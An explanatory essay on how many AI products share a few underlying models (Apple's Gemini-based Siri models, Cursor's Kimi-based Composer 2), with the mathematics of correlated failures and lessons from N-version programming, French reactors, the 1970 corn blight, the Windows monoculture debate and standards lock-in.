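# Industry standards in AI design and the risk of one engine behind many products

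## What AI products have in common underneath

Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's iPhones, and Gemini, the assistant on phones that run Google's Android system, compete for the same customers but have shared a supplier since 2026. That January, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next AI models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of AI models and its phone assistant, which has caused some confusion, but the two assistants are separate products, as 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* explains. The shared supplier raises the question of whether a flaw in Google's models, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of medical question, would also appear in Siri.

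Few companies can afford to train a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Most instead sell downstream products, which run on another company's model. A shared engine is a single component, usually a trained model, that provides the main function of many separately sold products. The worry is that one flaw in the engine can appear in all of them at once, even in products that customers picked because they seemed different. But one engine with thousands of users may also be tested more and repaired faster than a thousand engines with one user each. Both arguments depend on exactly what the products share, which a phrase like "powered by Gemini" doesn't specify.

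### The layers of an AI product

An AI product is a stack of parts, and companies can share one part without sharing the others. The bottom layer is the chips and the data centres that house them. Large models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel; NVIDIA is the best-known maker. The next layer is the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model on those chips and serves its answers. Above it is the model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the output is useful. A connecting protocol is an agreed format in which a model can request a file, a search or an action from another program (the Model Context Protocol is the main example). The application is the part the customer sees, together with the instructions and rules that determine what reaches the model.

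In the new Siri these layers have different owners. For the hardest requests, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip, all in Google's data centres. Apple still controls the software there, and its phones trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The application layer is Apple's own. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, a program named the System Orchestrator routes each request to a model, and answers about current events come from an Apple service rather than Google Search. An error in Google's search index therefore has no direct path into Siri, but a fire at one of the Google data centres it uses might disrupt the hardest requests.

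### Three ways to share a model

Two products can share a model in at least three ways, and a flaw spreads differently in each.

The simplest way for products to share a model is to call it over the internet. Each product sends the user's request to the supplier's servers and gets an answer back, without holding a copy of the model. AppleMagazine reports that developers outside Apple can call Gemini models in Google's cloud through Apple's programming framework. Every caller uses the same weights and so gets the same flaws, but the supplier's repairs also reach them all. If the servers stop, the part of each product that depends on them stops working too.

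A company can also fine-tune a copy of the weights, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. The model it starts from is called the base model. The copy begins with everything the base model has learned, good and bad, and diverges from it as training changes the weights. It doesn't receive the original developer's later updates, so a flaw fixed in the original may remain in the copies.

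In distillation, one model, the teacher, answers a large number of prompts, and a second model, the student, trains on those answers until its own come close. The student copies none of the teacher's weights and can have a different size and internal design, which is why the method suits small models for phones. It does pick up the teacher's behaviour, which can include mistakes and traits that nobody would spot in the answers themselves. After training, the student runs without the teacher, so an outage at the teacher's company won't affect it.

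A company can combine the three methods. For example, it might fine-tune a copy of one model on the outputs of another and then rent a third company's servers to run the result.

### Apple's arrangement with Google

Apple's arrangement is such a mixture, and only part of it is public. Apple and Google did not disclose terms in January, though Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cited an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. In June, Apple introduced the result, a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device. Two more, one for general requests and one for images, run on servers with Apple's chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and multi-step tasks on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud.

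In a talk to journalists that week, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained the four models on Apple chips on proprietary data and that they were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Refining a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and Apple's use of it is the firmest fact available about the model layer. According to MacRumors, he said the fifth model was similar in quality to Google's best. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, added that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" and none of the infrastructure through which Google serves them. This rules out the simplest kind of sharing, in which Siri would call the same Gemini that an Android phone calls.

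Federighi's sentence does not rule out a copy of Gemini's weights. As Macworld's *How much Gemini is really inside Siri AI?* (2026) notes, it is about the models that Google's customers get, so Apple could still have used a Gemini model that they don't. Press accounts disagree on whether it did. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* says that Apple's models "were built entirely independently of Gemini or any other models", on frameworks that Google provided. Macworld's reading of the same statements is that Apple seems to have started from Gemini's foundation models, rebuilt them for its own chips and retrained them on its own data.

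The word "entirely" in the iDrop version can't be right, because Gemini's outputs went into the training. The rest of the evidence favours Macworld's version but doesn't prove it. In January the companies' own wording was "based on Google's Gemini models", which is stronger than one would expect for a few frameworks and some training data. By June Apple's security engineers were using softer wording, "the technologies behind" the Gemini family. Apple also states that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but doesn't say in that post what the foundation was. If it was a set of Gemini weights, all five models descend from a Google model. If Apple trained it from scratch, Google's influence on the four smaller models comes mainly through distillation and design. Either way, Apple has a shared engine of its own, and a flaw in it could affect the phone,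 the server and the image editor together.

The origin of the largest model is the least clear. Before the launch, MacRumors (2026) relayed a report that cloud requests would fall back on one of Google's large Gemini models. After the launch, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) described a custom model of 1.2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) based on Gemini technology. A custom version of Gemini would count as a modified copy. The hardware is certainly shared, since the model runs in Google's data centers on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA confirms that its Blackwell GPUs do this work.

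So Siri could have the medical flaw too, in a changed form. A habit that shows in Gemini's outputs could have passed to the four smaller models through distillation, unless Apple's later training removed it. A flaw deep in Gemini's weights could be in all five models, if Macworld is right about where they started. If Google fixes the flaw in Gemini, nothing in Apple's description suggests that Siri would improve automatically.

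### A base model that came to light after launch

Apple announced its supplier in advance, but Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, did not. In March 2026 it launched a model named Composer 2 and presented it as its own work. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer had routed the product's internet traffic through a program on his own computer and found the name of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own staff with the discovery. Moonshot then confirmed that the model was Kimi in a friendly public message, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement, through a hosting company named Fireworks AI.

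Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes the extensive training Cursor added. Cursor chose this model after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, on how well they predicted the text of Cursor's own code, and on how efficiently they would run. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. Cursor continued its training on a large body of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. According to The Decoder, a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining, the long first stage of training on text and code.

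Composer 2 was built from a copy of Kimi's weights, with much more additional training than ordinary fine-tuning involves. That training changed the benchmark results and may have removed some of Kimi's flaws, but no one can infer the proportion of flaws inherited from the proportion of training effort. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. A firm that bought Composer 2 in the first hours after its release as a second opinion on a Kimi-based tool could not have known, without inspecting the traffic, that both products were built on Kimi.

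### How few suppliers there are

Market share estimates give a rough idea of how few companies many AI products depend on, though they disagree about which company leads. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, received 40% of what US enterprises spent on access to language models in 2025, while OpenAI received 27%. Two years earlier, OpenAI had held 50% and Anthropic 12% (*While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance*). A month after Menlo's estimate, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a survey with nearly the opposite ranking, in which OpenAI received about 56% of large firms' spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

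Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. Both disclose this, and it's fair to keep it in mind. But the two firms also surveyed different groups. Andreessen Horowitz questioned executives at 100 companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and left out startups, including the AI coding startups that buy model access in bulk. Menlo questioned over 150 technical leaders at both startups and enterprises for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). Since Anthropic is strongest in coding, that difference alone would make the results differ. Estimates of the whole market also vary widely. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that four widely cited figures for 2025 ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, depending on the region and on what each author counted as AI.

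Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, can see which AI suppliers its mostly American customers pay. The Decoder reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in this count in April 2026, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. By August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the figures at 43.8% and 39.8%. These shares don't measure how much each firm spends, and a firm that pays both suppliers is counted in both. In an earlier letter, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's economist, Kharazian, found that 16% of businesses paid both, up from 8% a year before.

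Two companies dominate in every source, with Google third among large firms. According to The Decoder's summary, executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected 53% of their 2026 model spending to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, which leaves 11% for everyone else. The survey also found that large firms have moved away from fine-tuning and towards writing better instructions for unmodified models. They therefore increasingly run on identical weights, although 81% of them use or test three or more model families.

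A supplier's market share, though, can both overstate and understate how much products share the same engine. It overstates sharing because one supplier sells several models. In that survey, 46% of OpenAI's customers had the then-recent GPT-5.2 in production, and many still used much older models. It understates sharing because it is based on who sells a product rather than which model the product runs on. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used open-source models, but it counted them by their payments to services that route requests among models. A company that subscribes to Cursor and runs Composer 2 all day would not be counted, even though its programmers rely on Kimi's weights.

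### Failure, frequency and control

Researchers use the word "monoculture" to describe many users or decision-makers relying on the same or very similar systems. People arguing about it tend to confuse three separate questions: whether failures happen together, whether they become rarer, and who controls the shared component.

Suppose that Siri and Gemini each mishandle one request in a hundred. A user who doubts one assistant can check with the other, as long as they mishandle different requests. But if something they share makes them mishandle the same ones, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the second assistant will repeat the error and seem to confirm it. Now suppose that extensive testing of the shared part cuts the rate to one in a thousand. The remaining failures still coincide, so a second opinion still doesn't help, but most people are better off because failures are much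 rarer. Whether sharing the part is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for many users to experience failures at once than for the same number to experience them at different times.

Control over a model can matter even if nothing breaks. Google can change the Gemini model that outside developers call, and they will all get the new one whether they want it or not, but it can't change a distilled model that is already on an iPhone. Moonshot can't retrain the copy of Kimi inside Composer 2, though it can set the terms on which Cursor gets the next Kimi model.

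## When a shared design raises risk and when it lowers it

Suppose 100 AI products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. They could run on separate engines that fail independently, or they could all run on one shared engine. Either way, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01, or one a year, so the total over many centuries would be about the same.

The difference is in how the failures are grouped. With separate engines, the chance of a year with no failures is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. At least one product therefore fails in about 63% of years, and usually only one or two do. With a shared engine, no product fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 fail in the remaining year. The chance that 100 independent engines all fail in the same year is 0.01 to the hundredth power, which is too small to matter.

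The usual measure of this grouping is the variance, the average squared distance between the actual number of failures and the expected number. For n products that each fail with probability p, it is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here r is the error correlation, the degree to which two systems tend to fail on the same cases. It is 0 for independent engines and 1 for engines that always fail together. Each product contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each ordered pair of different products adds r times that amount. In the example, the variance is 0.99 with separate engines and 99 with a shared one. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the variance from 0.99 to 10.8, because each of the 100 products is correlated with 99 others.

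The same formula gives the effective number of systems, which is how many fully independent systems would give the same protection:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r at 0.1, the 100 products are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding more products barely helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

The effective number matches only the variance, so two arrangements with the same effective number can have very different worst years. Suppose the 100 products are split evenly among ten independent engines. The average correlation between products is then 1/11, and the effective number is exactly 10. Suppose instead that each product has its own engine but all of them depend on one login service, which breaks about once in 1,090 years and causes all 100 to fail, a common-cause failure. If independent faults make up the rest of each product's 1%, the effective number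 is again exactly 10. But the chance that all 100 fail in a given year is one in 10²⁰ with the ten engines and about one in 1,090 with the login service. Estimating how bad the worst year could be requires knowing what the products share, which a correlation averaged over pairs doesn't show.

### How fast the harm grows

Whether the shared engine is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of products that fail. If each failure costs $1 million and the costs add up, society should expect to lose $1 million a year whether or not the products share an engine. Sharing changes only how much the loss varies from year to year, which may matter a lot to an insurer that covers all 100 products.

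Failures often do more harm when they happen together than when they happen separately. When one product fails, its customers can switch to another and engineers can give it their full attention. When all of them fail, customers have nothing to switch to. In a simple model, harm grows with the square of the number of products that fail in the same year, so ten failures are 100 times as bad as one. The expected square of a quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. If 100 products have separate engines that each fail independently about once in 100 years, the number of failures per year has a variance of 0.99 and a mean of 1, so the expected harm is 0.99 + 1², or 1.99. A shared engine that fails with probability q each year takes down all 100 products, so its expected harm is 100² × q, or 10,000q. The two are equal when q is 0.000199, about one failure in 5,000 years. The shared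 engine therefore has to be about 50 times more reliable than each separate engine to do no more expected harm.

This calculation assumes that the separate engines' errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, separate engines are worse than the calculation suggests, and a shared engine needs a smaller advantage to match them. The table shows the results for several levels of correlation.

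| Error correlation between separate engines | Variance of yearly failures | Effective number of engines | Times more reliable a shared engine must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 |

An argument against a shared engine is only as strong as the evidence that other engines would fail on different cases. Researchers have measured whether different AI models fail on the same cases.

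In other cases, a single failure anywhere is enough to cause disaster. Suppose all 100 products hold the same secret, such as the key that signs a bank's payments. The first leak does all the damage. The chance of disaster is 63% a year with separate engines and 1% with a shared one. Sharing would still be better even if the shared engine were 60 times as likely to fail as each separate one.

The people who choose engines usually don't bear all the harm. Suppose the shared engine fails once in 1,000 years and the alternatives fail ten times as often. Each customer gains by moving to the shared engine. But if harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, the expected harm rises from 1.99 to 10 once everyone has moved. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines a similar conflict in banking. A bank that spreads its investments lowers its own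 risk of failure, but when many banks spread theirs in the same way, they are exposed to the same losses and more likely to fail together.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Engines that share no parts can still have correlated errors. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a million. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical software. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and programmers are trying it again.

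The independence assumption is the weak point, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed. They imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If one picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

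probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is almost never true of a real task. When one program fails, that is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams copied nothing from each other.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 engines if we count wrong answers instead of yearly failures. Suppose that each engine gets 1% of questions wrong, but that only a tenth of the questions are hard. An engine picked at random misses a hard question one time in ten and never misses an easy one. Two engines will then both be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1%, of questions, which is ten times the rate we would expect if their errors were independent. The error correlation is the variance of difficulty divided by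 p(1 − p), which is 0.0009/0.0099, or 1/11. The effective number is therefore 10 again, so 100 engines built from scratch by separate teams give only as much protection as 10 independent ones.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case with more realistic numbers. They assumed that inputs vary in difficulty and that an average program fails on two in 10,000. They then asked how many versions would have to vote for the majority to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but under their assumptions it took 17. Voting can even make failures more likely. If 60% of all programs fail on certain inputs, the majority will tend to be wrong on them, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely still.

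Their model assumes that all the teams draw on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams are made to work differently, for example with different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and

probability that both fail = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

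The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two programs using different methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If the hard tenth of questions for each kind of engine were easy for the other, the two would never be wrong together.

Twelve years later, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) suspected that negative correlation might be little more than a mathematical curiosity, since no one could justify assuming it for a real system. A weaker but more useful conclusion is that a backup built by a different method is better than one built by the same method, if the two methods are otherwise equally good. If the second method is much worse, the pair can be less safe than two programs built by the good method. The conclusion also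 doesn't carry over to majority votes among three versions, where mixing methods sometimes makes things worse.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote one of 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which exposed its ambiguities, and the students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

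Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line.

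The failure counts also show that a low correlation can be misleading when failures are rare. Pairs of programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts, but the variance formula gives an error correlation of only about 0.02 and an effective number of about 18 out of 27. These two figures are rough because some programs were much worse than others. Two independent programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million, so even a slight tendency to fail together can produce many more joint failures than chance alone would.

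As Knight and Leveson pointed out, the experiment was limited because the programmers were students and the programs ran to at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed the experiment. The result was also less damning than its reputation suggests. Littlewood and colleagues point out that voting systems made from three of the 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some of these trios were worse than some single programs. Separate development therefore reduced failures, but by much less than the independence formula predicts.

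### French reactors and American corn

France's nuclear fleet shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of a common design. One company, EDF, runs all 56 reactors, which were built to a few designs. In the United States, many firms designed and built reactors. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares costs in the two countries. In France, the cost per unit of generating capacity more than doubled between reactors finished in 1980 and those finished in 2000. In the United States, it rose about 14-fold between 1972 and 1989.

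That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the American figure ends with one exceptionally expensive plant, Shoreham. In the same study's statistical model, which is better evidence, building fewer kinds of reactor at the same time shortened construction, which lowered costs. Experience also lowered costs, but only when the same firm built the same model again.

The risk of sharing a design became clear in late 2021. During a ten-year inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF found cracks near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021* records that the company then shut down Civaux 2 in November and Chooz 1 and 2 in December, and found similar signs in all three. These reactors and Civaux 1 make up the entire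 N4 design series. EDF also found cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to the older P'4 series.

By the end of the investigation, EDF had classed 16 of its 56 reactors as vulnerable, according to its *Universal Registration Document 2022*. These were all four N4 reactors and all twelve in the P'4 series, the newest of the 56, so old age can't explain the pattern. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, reported that the main factors were the geometry of the pipes and the heat and mechanical stress on them. EDF's output fell by 23% in 2022, to 279 terawatt-hours. ASN noted that many outages were already planned or were left over from maintenance the pandemic had delayed, so corrosion was not the only reason for the fall. World Nuclear News' *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages* (2023) put the company's loss for the year at €17.9 billion.

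In this case, harm grows faster than the number of failures. A power grid with spare capacity can absorb the loss of one reactor, but losing many at once may use up the whole reserve. ASN warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough margin for a fault common to several reactors, and it described the events of 2022 as an illustration of that problem.

But the common design also helped EDF contain the damage. After the discovery at Civaux 1, engineers knew where to look in the other N4 reactors, and they found the cracks before any of the pipes broke. ASN reported more than 110 laboratory examinations of cut-out welds, with results relevant to the whole fleet. It also reported a new inspection method that EDF would use on every reactor by the end of 2025. EDF decided to replace the vulnerable pipes in the P'4 series in one programme, which made the repairs easier to schedule. If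 the 56 reactors had had unrelated designs, engineers could have inferred much less about the others from a crack in one. The fleet was also less uniform than people tend to assume. Eight P4 reactors have the same power as the P'4 reactors, but they and the 32 smaller reactors were affected little or not at all.

Before the corn blight of 1970, a shared component had gone largely unnoticed. American farmers were planting many corn hybrids from competing seed companies, but most of those hybrids, by the usual estimate about 85% of the crop, carried a trait known as Texas cytoplasm. The trait kept the plants from producing pollen, so seed companies didn't have to remove tassels by hand to control which plants bred. It also made the plants vulnerable to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease destroyed roughly 15% of the national crop. Planting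 three hybrids as a precaution gave a farmer no more protection than planting one if all three carried the trait. Replacing the vulnerable hybrids was slow because seed companies had to grow new seed without the trait.

### The argument over Windows

Security researchers borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report published by a computer industry association, applied it to Microsoft Windows and argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly itself made computing less secure. *The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes a passage warning that critical infrastructure could be "disrupted in a single blow". Geer and his colleagues wanted to break the monoculture and have governments treat competition policy as part of security policy. The digital rights group EDRi reported that Daniel Geer's employer, the security firm @Stake, dismissed him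 over the report, saying he had released it without approval.

The example of 100 products leaves out deliberate attacks, which differ from accidental failures such as corroded pipes because attackers choose their targets. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why a common product suffers more infections than a rare one. Attackers prefer the common product because a successful attack reaches more machines, and a virus spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable. Under attack, the failure probability p therefore rises with the product's market share, so a shared engine can have more failures as well as larger ones.

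The reply came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University. (Schneider is not Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report.) The US Air Force had decided to give its desktop computers nearly identical software, and in October 2007 experts met at a workshop to consider the danger. In the final report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), the analysis depends on what the attacker exploits.

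Some attacks exploit how a machine is set up, such as an unsafe setting or a program that a user has installed. The experts believed that these were probably the most common. A monoculture is a good defence against them, because specialists can work out one safe configuration and install it everywhere, whereas in a varied network some machine will almost certainly be misconfigured. Uniformity makes attacks on flaws in the software itself worse, because every identical machine has the same flaw. The report also covers attacks that exploit the trust between machines, where an intruder who controls one computer can use it to take over the rest of the network. Variety can increase this risk, since it gives the intruder more kinds of weakness to try, and the intruder needs only one to succeed.

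The workshop advised going ahead with the uniform desktops and adding artificial diversity. Windows Vista, then new, placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory each time it ran. An attack that depended on finding code at a particular address would then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Administrators could still manage identical machines, while attackers faced a different memory layout on each one. But the defence worked only with some probability, and it turned break-ins into crashes, which helps little when a system has to keep running. Birman and Schneider also expected attackers to move on to flaws in the shared software once the easy configuration mistakes were gone. In the published version, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity was a sensible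 defence.

Bruce Schneier himself came to doubt the original argument. In Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also thought two systems were little better than one, because the diversity that protects a natural population comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes. The effective number partly supports him, since two operating systems can never count as more than two, and they count as fewer if their flaws overlap.

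The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Geer and colleagues were mostly concerned with one attack that hits the whole economy, while Birman and Schneider were mostly concerned with how an organisation should run its own desktops. An organisation can be right to standardise even if the country would be safer with several standards. Artificial diversity is also harder to apply to an AI model. Rearranging a program's memory leaves its intended behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't remove an error the model learned in training, so every copy will still have that error.

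### What a common design buys

The strongest argument for a common design is that product owners can pool their tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many tests in a row a program must pass before its owner can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below a given limit. It takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show that a program fails on no more than one request in 1,000, and about 46,000 to show no more than one in 10,000. Suppose the owners of the 100 products can run 460,000 tests between them. If they split the tests among 100 separate engines, each engine gets 4,600, enough to show that it fails on no more than one request in 1,000. If they run all the tests on one shared engine, they can show that it fails on no more than one in 100,000. This hundredfold improvement is twice the factor of 50 that the shared engine needed to break even when harm grew with the square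 of failures.

The comparison slightly overstates the case for the shared engine. Passing more tests makes people more confident in an engine, but the engine improves only if testers find faults and someone fixes them. Debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. If a hundred times more testing made an engine only ten times more reliable, it would fall well short of 50. The tests also have to resemble real use. As Littlewood and colleagues stress, a program's reliability can differ considerably from one user to another, and results from one setting don't carry over to the next. A thousand tests of a model on legal questions may reveal little about how well it will work in a product for nurses.

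Pooled experience helps most with faults too rare for testing to find. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of problem reports from large IBM systems, in which a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. The owner of a single machine would almost certainly never encounter a given one. Across 100,000 identical machines, each such fault would appear about 20 times a year, often enough for someone to report it. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed automating some of this work by having identical copies of a program share the monitoring for flaws and attacks, and alert the other copies when one finds something.

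When products share an engine, one repair can fix a known fault in all of them. With 100 separate engines, a fault common to 30 of them needs 30 repairs, and some of their owners may never learn that they have it. Testing the engines separately may also do less than hoped to keep their faults independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson had suggested that tests may catch the odd mistakes that one programmer makes and miss the subtle ones that many make, which could explain this effect. If AI companies all tune their models against the same tests, the remaining errors may be mostly ones that the models share.

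A bad repair to a shared design also reaches everyone who uses it, as happened when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024. Littlewood and colleagues point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. The cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the tests it has passed since the repair. Under that rule, a shared engine that changes every few weeks would lose much of its evidence from pooled testing with each update.

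Keeping designs separate also has a drawback, because the teams have to be kept apart. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 and later aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing did so because separate versions would have meant restricting communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the specification. Such a mistake would have gone into every version, however independently the teams worked. Boeing did use different processors in the redundant computers, since this didn't require restricting communication between its engineers.

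## How one design becomes an industry standard and spreads its flaws

Boeing was concerned about mistakes in the specification for a single aircraft, but the AI industry has specifications that thousands of companies follow. It also has designs that nobody specified, which engineers copy from one another. People call both "standards", and also use the word for rules about how a company should manage its AI work.

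### Three things called standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a standard for how organizations manage AI. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and audits itself at regular intervals. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard. As of late 2026, the standard is in force and voluntary. It makes procedures uniform but not technology, so two certified hospitals might run unrelated models or the same one.

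The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a more detailed set of standards for the EU's AI Act. They cover areas such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity in the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once the European Commission formally recognises one of these standards, a company that follows it will be presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. A draft on quality management was the first to reach public comment, in October 2025, and the set is still incomplete in late 2026. These standards won't prescribe a particular model or piece of code either. But if one of them leaves out an important test, every company that uses it as a checklist may skip that test.

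Technical interfaces standardize only the form of the messages that programs exchange. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current version dates from 28 July 2026. In practice, MCP also makes much of the code uniform, because most developers send and receive these messages with an official development kit, a library of ready-made code, instead of writing their own.

A design can become an industry standard without a written specification. Many model suppliers, for example, accept requests in the format that OpenAI devised for its own models, because their customers' software already uses it. That format is a de facto standard, a design that most of an industry follows because others do, without a law or standards body requiring it. An interface with a written specification can also be a de facto standard. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*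 (2026) applies the term to MCP, which no company has to use.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a design can win without being the best one. He assumed increasing returns, where a design becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it.

Suppose developers arrive one at a time and choose between two protocols. Protocol A is easy to start with. It is worth 10 to its first adopter, and each new adopter gets 1 more than the last. Protocol B takes more work at first, perhaps because developers have to set up security checks, so it is worth only 7 to its first adopter, but each new adopter gets 2 more than the last. The first developer compares 10 with 7 and picks A. The second compares 11 with 7 and also picks A. The gap keeps growing, so nobody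 has a reason to pick B. Yet the sixth developer gets 15 from A and would have got 17 from B if the first five had chosen it. The hundredth gets 109 from A and would have got 205 from B if everyone before had chosen it.

In the main version of the model, adopters want different things and arrive in random order. Suppose half of all developers value A at 1.5 more than B, the other half value B at 3.5 more than A, and each earlier adopter of a protocol adds 1 to its value. B is then better by 1 on average. At first each developer picks their favourite, so the lead moves up and down like a running count of coin tosses. If A gets four adopters ahead, its lead outweighs the 3.5, and developers who prefer B start choosing A as well. B needs to get only two ahead to win over those who prefer A. The chance that A gets four ahead before B gets two ahead is 2/(2 + 4), or one in three. The worse protocol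 therefore takes over the whole market a third of the time, purely because of the order in which developers arrive.

The result depends on returns continuing to rise. If each protocol stopped gaining value after its third adopter, A's lead could never be worth more than 3, B's supporters would stay with B, and the worse protocol couldn't take the whole market. The model also assumes that developers choose once and don't look ahead. Looking ahead wouldn't necessarily prevent this outcome, since a developer who expects A to win has a reason to choose it even sooner.

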